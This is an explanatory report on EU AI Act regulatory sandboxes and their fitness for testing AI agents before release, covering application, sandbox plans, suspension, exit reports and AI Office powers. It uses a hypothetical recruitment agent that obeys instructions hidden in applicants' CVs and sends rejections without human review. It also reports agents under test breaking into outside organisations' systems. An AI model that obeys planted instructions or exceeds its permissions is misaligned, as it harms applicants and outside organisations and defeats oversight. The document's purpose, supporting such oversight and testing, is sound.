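# Using AI regulatory sandboxes to test agent safety before deployment

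## What is an AI regulatory sandbox, and why consider one for testing agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, email, code or payments. A company might give one access to its recruitment inbox and ask it to read the applications, rank the candidates, write to the best of them and book interviews. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake, such as treating an unfamiliar foreign degree as no degree, carries through to the rejection letters. Because the agent uses real tools, applicants receive those letters. A developer learns little about this behaviour from design documents or from the agent's answers to single questions. Someone has to run the agent through whole tasks and watch what it does, preferably before customers depend on it.

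Usually that somebody is the company that made the agent, which knows it best but also profits from releasing it. An AI regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme that brings in a public authority to supervise the development and testing of an AI system under an agreed plan. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires every member state to have one. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note by Marcelin for the European Parliament, traces these sandboxes to the European Commission's original proposal for the Act in April 2021. Companies were not yet selling agents of this kind then, so it is unclear whether sandboxes suit such agents.

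### The legal definition

Point 55 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the web edition of the Act's definitions, defines a sandbox as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority". A competent authority is the national body that runs a sandbox or enforces the Act. The framework lets companies develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under supervision, "where appropriate in real-world conditions". The work follows a sandbox plan, in which the company and the authority agree on the aims, conditions, methods and timetable.

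Two aspects of this definition matter for agents. It describes a legal and administrative framework and mentions no laboratory or computer system. It also offers companies the possibility of testing without requiring them to test. A project in which the company and the authority spent six months on documentation and never ran the system would arguably still fit.

The word "sandbox" is misleading here because software engineers used it first. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) explains that it meant a segregated computer environment where developers could run suspicious code or stage attacks without endangering the host device or network. Engineers still test agents in such closed systems. It is clearer to call these isolated test environments and keep "sandbox" for the supervised programme. A sandbox project may run an agent inside an isolated test environment,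 but it doesn't have to, since an authority can run a sandbox through meetings. A company can also test an agent in an isolated environment without involving any official.

### From mobile money to the AI Act

The regulatory sandbox, as a supervised programme, comes from finance. Innovations' *Why “Regulatory Sandboxes” May Hold the Key to Responsible Digital Financial Inclusion* quotes John Owens, an adviser on digital financial services, who dates the original one to the Philippines in 2004. Globe, a telephone company, took a plan for mobile money to the central bank after its rival Smart Communications had started such a service with the bank's involvement. The country had no rules on mobile money. The central bank relaxed its conventional requirements, let the two firms run pilots under close supervision, and issued formal guidelines on electronic money five years later.

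Whether the Philippine pilot was a sandbox depends on how strictly one defines the term. The World Bank defines sandboxes as formal programmes that firms apply to enter, and puts "test and learn" arrangements like this one, which a regulator makes for one business at a time, in a separate category. By that classification, the pilot was a forerunner of sandboxes. Later programmes still hoped to repeat its sequence of running the experiment first and writing the rule afterwards.

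The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed in 2012 with Project Catalyst, but Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made the term popular. According to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the regulator proposed its sandbox in November 2015 and opened it to applications in June 2016. The sandbox ran two six-month test periods a year, in which firms tried out new products on the live market. Each firm had a case officer at the regulator. Most firms could not lawfully trade without an authorisation, so the regulator granted them a restricted one that capped their volume of business during the test. It could also waive rules, give individual guidance, or issue a letter promising no enforcement action.

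Many of these firms wanted to know whether customers would buy the product and at what price, which is a very different question from whether an autonomous system stays within its instructions. The British programme sometimes touched on the second question too, such as when it had a qualified financial adviser review the advice an automated service produced.

By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries, and regulators in energy, transport, health and telecommunications had set up their own. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the AI Act as a new and unique setting for sandboxes because of the breadth of the risks involved. Unlike a financial regulator, an AI authority may have to deal with a recruitment agent one month and a diagnostic tool the next.

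### Relaxed rules, guidance, or a place to test

Programmes called sandboxes differ considerably in what they offer participants. There are three main possibilities, and many programmes offer only one or two.

A sandbox may relax the rules for its participants. The British restricted authorisation is the standard example, and some writers treat such exemptions as the defining feature of a sandbox. Under the Commission's looser view, a sandbox must involve a competent authority but need not include any exemption.

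Sandboxes can also offer guidance from the regulator on what the law requires. Data protection authorities in France, Norway and Denmark run sandboxes for this purpose, often for products that use AI. They cannot suspend the rules, because EU data protection law does not allow it, so participants join to talk with the regulator. The French authority says "sandbox" rather than "regulatory sandbox" because taking part removes no legal constraint.

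A sandbox may also provide a place to test, and this feature varies most. In some programmes, the "controlled environment" is only permission to try a product on a small number of real customers with safeguards. In others, the organisers supply premises, equipment or data. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, distinguishes laboratories, where testers examine single technical properties under strict control, from simulated environments and from testbeds in real or nearly real conditions. For the recruitment agent, a laboratory test might check whether it reads a date correctly. A simulation would give it an invented company and inbox. In a real-world test, it would send letters to actual people.

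### The AI Act in outline

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data quality, technical documentation and human oversight, among other things. High-risk systems are those used in certain listed areas, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, and the rest face few requirements or none.

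Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer that uses the recruitment agent is the deployer. Sandboxes are for providers and prospective providers.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. The provider usually does this itself, but some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation approved for the task. These include some biometric systems and some AI in products that already need an outside check. Once the system is on sale, a market surveillance authority can inspect it and order corrections.

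This differs from medicines or banking, where a company needs permission before it starts. In most cases, the AI Act lets a provider release a high-risk agent that no official has seen in operation. The main reason to consider sandboxes for testing agents is that the Act gives public authorities few other opportunities to watch a system before its release. A European sandbox can also offer companies less than the British one did, because there is usually no licensing process to shorten or waive.

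Under the current Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities may not impose fines under the Act on participants that keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable for damage to third parties. The protection from fines may matter little, since most of the Act's duties begin only when a system goes on the market or into service, which happens after the sandbox project. It could matter more under other laws. Data protection law, for instance, applies as soon as a developer processes personal data, and participants are protected from fines under that law if the responsible authority took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance.

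The Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and on which companies build many systems. The recruitment agent is a system made up of such a model and its instructions, tools and permissions. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems. Sandboxes admit systems, so a project would examine the whole agent. The model often comes from another company, so the agent's provider may know only part of how it was developed.

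### A duty with a later deadline

Each member state must have at least one sandbox at national level. It can set one up alone or with other states, or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage. Companies can choose whether to take part.

The original deadline was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantial amendment to the Act, moved it to 2 August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the new law as Regulation 2026/1744, in force from 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Few states would have met that deadline. When negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May, one of the 27 had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

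The amendment also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said this was because technical standards were late and states had been slow to set up national authorities. Sandboxes and the requirements for listed uses would originally have started on the same day, but the sandboxes now start four months earlier. If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the maker of an AI recruitment agent there has four months of supervised work before the requirements apply, which is less than a single test period in the British programme.

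### Two readings of the same law

What would happen in those months is less clear than one might expect, because the legal texts support two different pictures of a sandbox.

On one reading, a sandbox is a place to test how a system behaves. The definition includes testing, and Article 57 requires authorities to provide guidance, supervision and support "as appropriate", aimed at identifying risks, testing, and finding measures to reduce those risks. An authority can suspend a project if a significant risk has no effective remedy. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and their results. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, supporters value sandboxes because they let regulators see AI systems in operation and learn where the risks appear, instead of writing rules in the abstract.

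On the other reading, a sandbox is a forum for legal advice. The five objectives in Article 57 are legal certainty, the sharing of best practices, innovation and competitiveness, regulatory learning, and faster access to the market. Safety is not among them, though it appears elsewhere in the article. In November 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes. Their preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), states that participation "should focus on issues that may raise legal uncertainty". Authorities are only "encouraged to offer or refer to" testing infrastructure, and leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval of the system. Germany's regulator describes sandboxes similarly. In the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, businesses bring "new and complex legal questions" for examination under the guidance of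 the authorities, and real-world testing may also take place.

The legal-advice reading seems somewhat stronger on the wording alone, since guidance on the law is mandatory and testing equipment is optional. But nothing in the texts prevents an authority with the means and a willing provider from testing an agent thoroughly.

The recruitment agent's maker may want to know whether the agent counts as high-risk, or which company is the provider when the model comes from elsewhere. A competent lawyer can settle both questions from documents. But testing is needed to find out whether the agent sends rejections before a human has looked at them, or obeys an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV. An authority can answer those questions only if it has staff who can run the agent and record what it does.

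## What happens in a sandbox, from application to exit?

The maker of the recruitment agent would follow much the same steps in any member state. It applies, the authority selects it, the two agree on a plan, and the authority supervises the work and then writes up what happened. For most of these steps, a record of what people did will satisfy the rules, but for a few the authority needs to know how the agent behaves.

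### Where the rules come from

Article 57 of the AI Act sets out the basic procedure, and Article 58 requires the Commission to specify the details. The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), widened that requirement to cover sandbox governance, including the role of data protection authorities. In response, the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 on 10 November 2026 and published it the next day. The implementing regulation covers every sandbox under the Act.

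An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), had been public for almost a year. The Commission released it on 2 December 2025 and took comments until the end of that month, and the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on 6 March. The draft's cover note describes its contents as preliminary views, but it is still useful because its articles list what each sandbox document would contain. The preamble to the adopted regulation, which Europalov reproduces, confirms parts of that scheme and changes others. A preamble explains the binding articles and creates no duties of its own. Details that come only from the draft show what the Commission intended in 2025, and the final articles may differ.

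The AI Board, in which member states coordinate their work on the Act, can add templates and guidance. Under the draft, authorities only had to take these into account. Under the adopted preamble, authorities should apply the templates and adjust them only where strictly necessary for a project.

This change could affect agent testing considerably. If the Board's template for a sandbox plan had a heading for the test tasks, the number of runs and which failures to count, an authority that left it out would have to justify doing so. If the template has no such heading, an authority that wants one must show that adding it is strictly necessary, while taking care not to increase the administrative burden on participants. The Board may update its templates in light of experience and new technology, so it could add such a heading without a change to the law.

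### Application and selection

Article 58, as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes*, opens sandboxes to any provider or prospective provider that meets the eligibility and selection criteria. These criteria must be transparent and fair, and the authority must give its decision within three months.

The European Commission's draft required applicants to fill in a form about themselves and their project. To be eligible, an applicant had to be a provider or prospective provider, public or private, and a company with no office or branch in the EU needed an authorised representative there. The system also could not already be on the market or in service, unless it was about to undergo a substantial modification. Providers could apply together with deployers, so the maker of the recruitment agent could apply with an employer that planned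 to use it. The draft did not require test results at this stage, so an applicant could be admitted based on a description.

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a place, because authorities may take their own capacity into account. The draft told them to consider at least five things:

- whether the applicant needs a sandbox, because of specific regulatory or practical difficulties
- how much regulators could learn from the project, and how widely the lessons would apply
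- what the project would contribute to the public interest and EU policy
- how mature and economically viable the proposal is
- how innovative the system is

The adopted preamble keeps these themes but explains several differently. It now includes the lack of a testing environment, physical, digital or mixed, among the practical difficulties that can justify a place. A small company with nowhere safe to run its agent could therefore give that as its reason for applying. Under the draft preamble, authorities were also supposed to look at the "maturity and competitiveness" of the system itself. In the final version, they may consider the maturity of the proposal in light of their capacity, and competitiveness appears only as a benefit to the sector and to Europe's AI industry.

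The meaning of "innovative" has also widened. In the draft preamble, it covered novel technology or a novel application of technology. The final version adds novel measures to comply with the law, stronger safeguards for fundamental rights, and improved safety performance. An agent built entirely from familiar components might therefore qualify because its maker had found a better way to make it stop and ask before sending a rejection.

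These changes make it easier to admit a project whose main purpose is to test safety, but none of the criteria ranks applicants by how much harm their systems could do. An authority that wanted to prioritize the most dangerous agents would have to argue that they offer the most regulatory learning or public benefit. It could also focus temporarily on several sectors where the Act is proving hard to apply, or add its own criterion if it can justify it as reasonable and proportionate.

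A rejected applicant can appeal against a finding that it was ineligible or against the selection outcome. The appeal procedure must let the applicant be heard and see its file, and the authority must give reasons for its decision.

### Fees and priority for small firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, have priority if they meet the criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. They take part free of charge unless the project causes exceptional costs. The adopted preamble extends this pricing to public bodies, which were not mentioned in the draft. For other participants, the draft allowed a fee "proportionate to the costs incurred", while the adopted preamble allows authorities to charge the actual cost of their services. Authorities must announce the fees before participation starts.

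Exceptional costs could become a practical issue in testing agents. Testing an agent properly means running it through many long tasks, paying for the underlying model each time, and having someone read what it did. The European Commission's draft defined exceptional costs as those beyond what the authority could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. If a start-up's plan includes 2,000 test runs, the authority has foreseen the expense and probably cannot charge the start-up for it. An authority with a small budget then has a financial reason to agree to a plan with few tests, or to leave the company to run the tests.

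### The sandbox plan

Article 57 requires the provider and the authority to agree a specific plan with appropriate safeguards. The draft listed what it would have to contain as a minimum:

- information about the applicant and the AI system
- an estimated timeline with an end date
- the objectives of the project and the scope of its activities
- the legal requirements that the project will examine, under the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU law
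- whether the system processes personal data, and whether the data protection authority needs to be involved
- safeguards for managing risk, and a procedure for monitoring and reporting serious incidents, where the likely risks call for them
- a plan for real-world testing, if there is to be any

Under the adopted preamble's shorter description, the plan should address the participant's needs and specify the objectives, the risk safeguards, and the support that the authority and others will provide.

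Article 57 sets no minimum test, metric or pass mark. The draft articles contained none either, and the adopted preamble mentions none. How much anyone learns about the agent's behaviour therefore depends mostly on two items in the list, the scope of activities and the legal requirements under examination. If the project deals only with technical documentation, the authority can assess it by reading. Human oversight is harder to judge on paper, and the authority would want to watch a recruiter try to stop the agent before it rejects a candidate.

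Two different plans for the same recruitment agent could both satisfy every item on the draft's list. In one, the company runs the agent on 1,000 invented applications, hides instructions in 50 of the CVs, and counts how often the agent follows them. The other consists of four meetings about whether the agent is high-risk and who its provider is.

The authority cannot impose the more demanding plan without the provider's agreement. Under the draft, the two negotiate the plan after the authority has selected the project, when refusing to go ahead would be awkward for both. Article 57 does not specify what happens if they fail to agree. The provider also has some reason to prefer modest commitments, because its protection from fines depends on keeping to the plan.

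The draft set no standard length for a project, which was to depend on the authority's capacity, the project's complexity, and how much of the conformity assessment the work would cover. The two sides could agree to an extension no later than 30 days before the planned end. They could also update the plan, which agent developers would probably need to do. If the supplier of the underlying model replaced it during the project, the earlier test results might no longer describe the agent. The draft permitted retesting in that case but did not require it.

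### Supervision and records

Once work begins, the authority has to explain regulatory expectations and how the provider can meet them. Article 57 also calls for guidance, supervision and support, as appropriate, on risks, testing and mitigation measures "and their effectiveness". The mention of effectiveness is the closest the general procedure comes to requiring evidence of behaviour. A company can describe in a document how its agent filters out hidden instructions, but someone has to send the agent such instructions to find out whether the filter works. Because the article says "as appropriate", the authority can decide how far to go, and it is not required to run the system itself.

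Data protection authorities must take part in the sandbox where the system processes personal data, as a recruitment agent does. Other authorities must also take part when a project falls within their remit, and the adopted preamble names those that protect fundamental rights. An equality body might notice a pattern in the agent's rankings that an AI regulator would miss.

The adopted preamble encourages authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer participants to it, whereas the draft mentioned only cooperating with existing facilities and using them. Authorities can involve standards organisations, research laboratories and civil society groups where appropriate. They can also involve notified bodies, which would learn early about the project and how well its activities match current benchmarks and testing methods. Taking part must not compromise the notified bodies' own tasks,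 because they may later have to assess the same system.

The European Commission's draft required authorities to keep secure records of sandbox activities and of the systems that participants develop or test there. Authorities could also ask participants for more information when supervision required it. A diary of meetings and test dates would arguably meet the record-keeping requirement, but it would be little help in working out why the agent rejected a candidate. That requires the agent's instructions, the messages it read, and each action it took with its tools. An authority could ask participants for logs of these, but the draft did not require anyone to keep them.

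The draft did require authorities to publish benchmarks, testing tools and technical specifications that came out of sandbox projects, as long as these had proved relevant to compliance and infringed no intellectual property rights. If one authority had built a good set of invented job applications for testing, others could have used it. But the requirement would have helped only where a project had produced such a tool.

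### When an authority can suspend a project

Suspension is the step that depends most directly on what the system does. Under Article 57, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during development or testing must be adequately mitigated. If a risk can't be effectively mitigated, the authority can suspend the project temporarily or permanently, and must inform the Commission's AI Office.

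So discovering a serious fault does not by itself end a project. Suppose the recruitment agent sends rejections before a human has looked at them. This could well be a significant risk to fundamental rights, since people may miss out on jobs because of an unchecked error. But the company can remove the agent's permission to send email and have a recruiter send the rejections instead. That is an effective mitigation, so the project continues.

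Developers can remedy most faults in agents, because they can nearly always remove a tool or add an approval step, though doing so may also remove much of the reason for buying the agent. Permanent suspension would therefore probably be rare, and would mainly affect agents whose developers refuse to restrict them or whose restrictions fail in tests. Article 57 does not define "significant" or "effective", so the authority has to decide for itself whether, for example, a filter that catches 95 per cent of hidden instructions is good enough.

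Article 57 mentions suspending the tests, then, after a comma, suspending participation "if no effective mitigation is possible". Because of the comma, the condition can be read as applying only to participation, which would let an authority halt a test at once and discuss remedies afterwards. This reading would be more practical for an agent that is working through hundreds of applications an hour. The European Commission's draft attached the condition to both kinds of suspension.

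The draft also let the authority consider mitigation impossible if the plan's conditions were breached. If the plan limited the agent to invented applicants and the agent wrote to a real one, the authority could have stopped the project without first showing that the risk was significant. Authorities would therefore have good reason to write precise limits into the plan, such as which accounts the agent may open and whom it may contact. A participant could also ask for a suspension, giving its reasons.

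Suspension has two weaknesses as a safety measure. An authority can only act on risks that someone has found, and a project without tests is unlikely to reveal many. Suspension also stops the sandbox work without itself banning the system. Because participation is voluntary, the provider could still carry out its own conformity assessment and release the agent. The authorities keep their ordinary powers to intervene, although Article 57 requires them to use their discretion in sandbox projects with the aim of supporting innovation.

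### The written proof and the exit report

A project leaves behind two documents. Article 57 describes each in a single sentence, and the draft added detail.

| | Written proof | Exit report |
|---|---|---|
| When the authority provides it | When the provider requests it | After participation; within two months under the draft |
| Contents under Article 57 | Activities successfully carried out | Activities carried out, related results and learning outcomes |
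| Further contents in the draft | Types of activity and the sector; legal requirements evaluated; whether the project was completed | The same items, plus the main regulatory issues and how the parties resolved them; recommendations, tools, benchmarks or measures that others could reuse; any serious incidents; lessons for similar cases |

The word "successfully" in the written proof could mislead a customer, because it describes the company's activities in the sandbox rather than the agent's performance. If the company ran its 1,000 invented applications as planned and the agent obeyed 20 of the 50 hidden instructions, the company would have carried out the test successfully even though its agent did badly. The draft required the written proof to name the type of activity, such as testing or validation, but not to include the score.

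Article 57 requires the exit report to include results, so if the project tested the agent, the report should contain the score. If the project consisted of legal discussions, the "related results" would be legal conclusions, and the report would be complete without mentioning the agent's conduct. The draft's additional items also mostly concerned regulatory issues and reusable lessons. Only the record of serious incidents necessarily concerned what had gone wrong.

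Under the draft, the authority would evaluate the project's activities and progress against the plan's objectives before writing either document, so the plan again determines what counts as success. If the authority had agreed to find out how often the agent obeys hidden instructions, it would have to report whether the project had done so. A project whose objective was to clarify the agent's legal classification would succeed by getting a clear answer, even if the agent had never run.

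### The legal effect of completing a sandbox

Leaving a sandbox does not count as approval or create a presumption of conformity, so authorities need not assume that the system meets the Act's requirements. Companies can obtain that presumption by following a harmonised European standard, but only for the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's draft added that neither document counts as a declaration of conformity, in which a provider formally takes responsibility for its system's compliance.

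Providers may still use the documents to demonstrate compliance, and Article 57 obliges market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to take them "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". A notified body might accept the sandbox's test of human oversight and not repeat it. It could also conclude that the test was too small and run its own, because Article 57 does not require it to accept any particular finding.

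Many agents would have no outside assessment for an exit report to speed up. The maker of a recruitment agent, for example, normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so its exit report would matter mainly if an authority later inspected the agent. Detailed results in the report would then help the company. A list of meetings would have some value as evidence that the company had sought advice, but the inspector would learn little about the agent from it.

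Article 57 directs authorities to treat the documents favourably but does not specify what should follow if an exit report describes serious failures. A provider that did poorly could decide not to request the written proof, and it has no obligation to rely on the exit report. The draft partly closed this gap by requiring the sandbox authority to supply information beyond the two documents if a market surveillance authority asked about a system already on sale. This would help only if the market surveillance authority already had a reason to ask.

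Another goal in the adopted preamble is mutual recognition, so that results from one country's sandbox count in another. Common templates make this easier because officials will find the same headings in reports from other countries, but they do not make the results comparable. Two authorities could each report testing a recruitment agent for robustness when one had used 50 applications and the other 5,000.

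### After the exit

Article 57 does not require anyone to check on a system after its maker leaves the sandbox. The draft allowed voluntary follow-up to assess how useful participation had been, gather information that could encourage innovation and uptake, and supply material for the authority's annual report. These purposes did not include checking whether the agent still behaved as it had in the tests.

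The provider is mainly responsible for monitoring a high-risk system after release, and must do so under its own plan. According to the amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on these plans, with a template. The deadline for opening the sandboxes is one month earlier, so the first participants may have to decide which test results to track after release before they see the template.

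## Which agents could enter, and would their makers apply?

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. As with any other AI system, an agent's access to a sandbox depends on what its maker intends it for and how close it is to release. Under the 2026 amendment, it also depends on who built the underlying model, which determines whether a national authority or the Commission's AI Office supervises the agent, and therefore which sandbox could take it.

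### Agents that are still in development

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development work on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other laws, such as data protection law, still apply. A company that runs its recruitment agent on invented applicants in its own offices therefore has no duties under the Act yet, and can test as much or as little as it likes without telling an authority.

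Sandboxes operate before deployment. A company that joins one invites officials to supervise work that the Act would not otherwise regulate, so it needs a good reason to apply.

It isn't always clear when development ends. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the maker's own use in the EU. A company whose recruiters rely on the agent to fill real vacancies has probably passed that point, even if it has never sold a copy. A separate exclusion in Article 2(6) covers systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Companies asked for guidance on how the two exclusions work in practice. In its November 2025 proposal to the European Parliament and Council, the Commission promised to prioritize work on that guidance.

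### A start-up's recruitment agent

Suppose a ten-person company builds its recruitment agent on a model rented from a large laboratory. The agent is high-risk, and a national authority supervises it. The company can apply to its national sandbox, where it would have priority and normally pay nothing.

Genicot's *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025) calls high-risk systems "the most logical candidates" for sandboxes, because most of the Act's obligations fall on them. Spain's pilot sandbox, which opened before the deadline, fits this view. Deirdre Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* describes the 12 projects that Spain selected from 44 applications. Two of them concerned employment. One checked candidates' applications against job requirements, and the other matched freelancers with business projects.

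The authority could examine everything the start-up controls, including the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, and the logs of its actions. It would see far less of the model, because the start-up only exchanges text with it over the internet and can't show officials training data or internal safety tests that it has never seen. The Act requires model providers to document their models' capabilities and limitations for the companies that build on them. The start-up could share this documentation, but it would not replace access to the model.

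If a market surveillance authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, Article 75(3) also lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. But a sandbox project is cooperative, so it is doubtful that it counts as an investigation. The authority would probably have to rely on the laboratory's goodwill.

Limited access to the model wouldn't matter much for many tests. For example, the authority can run the agent to find out whether it obeys an instruction hidden in a CV. Limited access becomes a problem when the agent fails and someone has to work out why, or when the laboratory replaces the model and the start-up doesn't know what has changed.

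### An office or coding agent

An agent that answers email and books travel, or edits a company's software, usually has no purpose on the high-risk list, but it is still eligible. The preamble to the Commission's detailed rules, which Europalov reproduces, opens sandboxes to any provider that falls within the scope of the Act and meets the conditions.

A sandbox would have little to examine in an agent that isn't high-risk, because the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A coding agent can do serious damage by deleting a customer's database, but the Act sets no requirement for such agents that the maker could have tested it against. The maker may have to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but that is little to test in a project lasting months. An authority with few places would probably prefer the recruitment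 agent, and Spain restricted its pilot to high-risk systems.

However, it can be unclear whether an office agent is high-risk, because that depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. A provider might describe its agent as a tool for administrative work, and a customer might then ask it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's purpose in this way can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties.

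The original provider would want to know how clearly its terms must forbid such uses, and whether the agent itself should refuse. Sandboxes are supposed to address this kind of uncertainty. The authority could investigate the second question by giving the agent 100 differently phrased requests to rank candidates and counting how many it declined. A project could also examine data protection law, since an agent that reads an inbox processes the personal data of everyone who writes to it.

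If the office agent runs on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and has the same limited view of the model as in the recruitment case.

### When one company makes both the agent and the model

Under Article 75(1), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or two companies in the same group, developed both. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. Even when one company made both the model and the system, national authorities remain responsible for some areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also remain responsible for certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

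| Agent | Who made the model | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent from a start-up | Another company | National authority |
| Recruitment agent from a model developer | The same company | AI Office |
| Coding agent from a model developer's subsidiary | The parent company | AI Office |
| Agent that serves as a safety component in an electricity grid | The same company | National authority |
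| Credit-scoring agent from a bank | The same bank | National financial supervisor |
| Shopping agent within a very large online platform | Any company | AI Office |

Two recruitment agents that do the same job can therefore have different supervisors. The Commission justified this by arguing that the AI Office already evaluates models and could assess a model and the system built on it together.

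The arrangement covers most agents from frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, so these agents probably cannot enter a national sandbox. The amended Article 57 preserves the right of member states to run sandboxes for systems "under their supervision", and the amendment's preamble states the aim of avoiding overlap between national sandboxes and one at Union level. The Commission's detailed rules promise broad access to any provider, but they don't transfer supervision from the AI Office to national authorities.

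An agent that the laboratory is about to release would be eligible for a Union-level sandbox. Sandboxes are poorly suited to agents that a laboratory keeps for itself, however capable they are. If employees in the EU already use such an agent for their ordinary work, the laboratory has probably put it into service. Under the Commission's 2025 draft rules, the laboratory could then apply only if it was about to modify the agent substantially. If the laboratory uses the agent only for scientific research, Article 2(6) may exclude it from the Act. An agent that runs only in California, for staff there, may also fall outside the Act until the laboratory brings it to the EU.

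### A sandbox that the AI Office may set up

The new Article 57(3a) allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises under Article 75(1). The Commission's detailed rules of November 2026 still use "may" for this Union-level sandbox, and neither the rules nor the Act sets a date for it.

In its proposal to the European Parliament and Council, the Commission said the first EU sandbox should be operational in 2028. It estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 38 of them additional. Three contract employees, redeployed from other work, would set up and run the sandbox. They could probably handle applications and legal advice for a few projects, but they could hardly run long agent tests and read the logs as well without help from colleagues who evaluate models.

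That collaboration would be the main attraction of a Union-level sandbox. In a national sandbox, officials see the agent but little of the model. The AI Office could examine both, and when a test went wrong, it could ask the laboratory whether the model's training or the agent's permissions caused the problem. The proposal also specifically mentioned the AI Office's need to develop strategies for agentic AI.

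However, the AI Office must give priority to small and medium-sized enterprises and to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large for that category, so the largest laboratories would not come first. A young European company that trains its own model and builds an agent on it would benefit most. Until the sandbox opens, a frontier laboratory that wants an EU authority to supervise tests of its agent has no obvious programme to join.

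### Powers that do not depend on consent

The AI Office already has stronger tools for examining models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), it has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documentation, carry out evaluations and request access to frontier models. It can fine non-compliant companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people in July.

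*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In its first formal requests for information, the Commission asked how companies secure their models, allow independent outside testing, and monitor models after release. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares the legal powers exist but the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and expertise to use them.

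Entering a sandbox is voluntary, but laboratories are legally bound to comply with these powers. However, a model evaluation may reveal little about a particular agent, whose behaviour also depends on its tools, its permissions and the instructions around the model. For agents it supervises, the AI Office can also order access to the system, inspect premises and appoint independent experts. But it has these powers to enforce the Act, and few of the Act's requirements apply to an ordinary coding agent.

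Whether the powers over models apply before release is disputed. The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation that relies on concepts such as "placing on the market". The question became urgent in 2026, when agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such cases.

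This dispute affects how much a Union-level sandbox would add. If the Commission is right, the AI Office can examine an unreleased model without the laboratory's consent, and a sandbox would mainly allow a closer look at the complete agent. If the Act's powers begin only at release, a sandbox may be the only way under the Act for EU officials to see a laboratory's agent before release, and only with the laboratory's cooperation.

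### What the protection from fines is worth

The Act excludes most of the recruitment start-up's work before release, so the Act's protection from fines appears to cover fines the company did not face.

Ahern, by contrast, argues that the relevant provisions of the Act do apply during a sandbox project, because lawmakers would otherwise have had no reason to protect participants from fines. This argument has some force, but the protection could have a purpose even if the usual duties do not apply yet. For example, it could cover breaches of the rules on real-world testing or help a company that is modifying a system already on sale.

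Even without a fine, an authority could find that a participant had broken the law. Participants also remain liable to anyone the agent harms, so Ahern suggests requiring them to buy insurance that would compensate third parties.

The matching protection from fines under data protection law is more useful, because a start-up that wants to improve its agent using old job applications needs a lawful basis for doing so from the first day. But this protection is not fully secure. The AI Act also states that it does not affect data protection law or the powers of the authorities that enforce it, so a data protection authority might argue that the Act cannot stop it from imposing a fine.

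Article 59 lets some participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose. It applies only to systems that serve a substantial public interest in listed areas such as health, energy and transport. Recruitment is not listed. Ahern expects the conditions to be burdensome even for projects that qualify.

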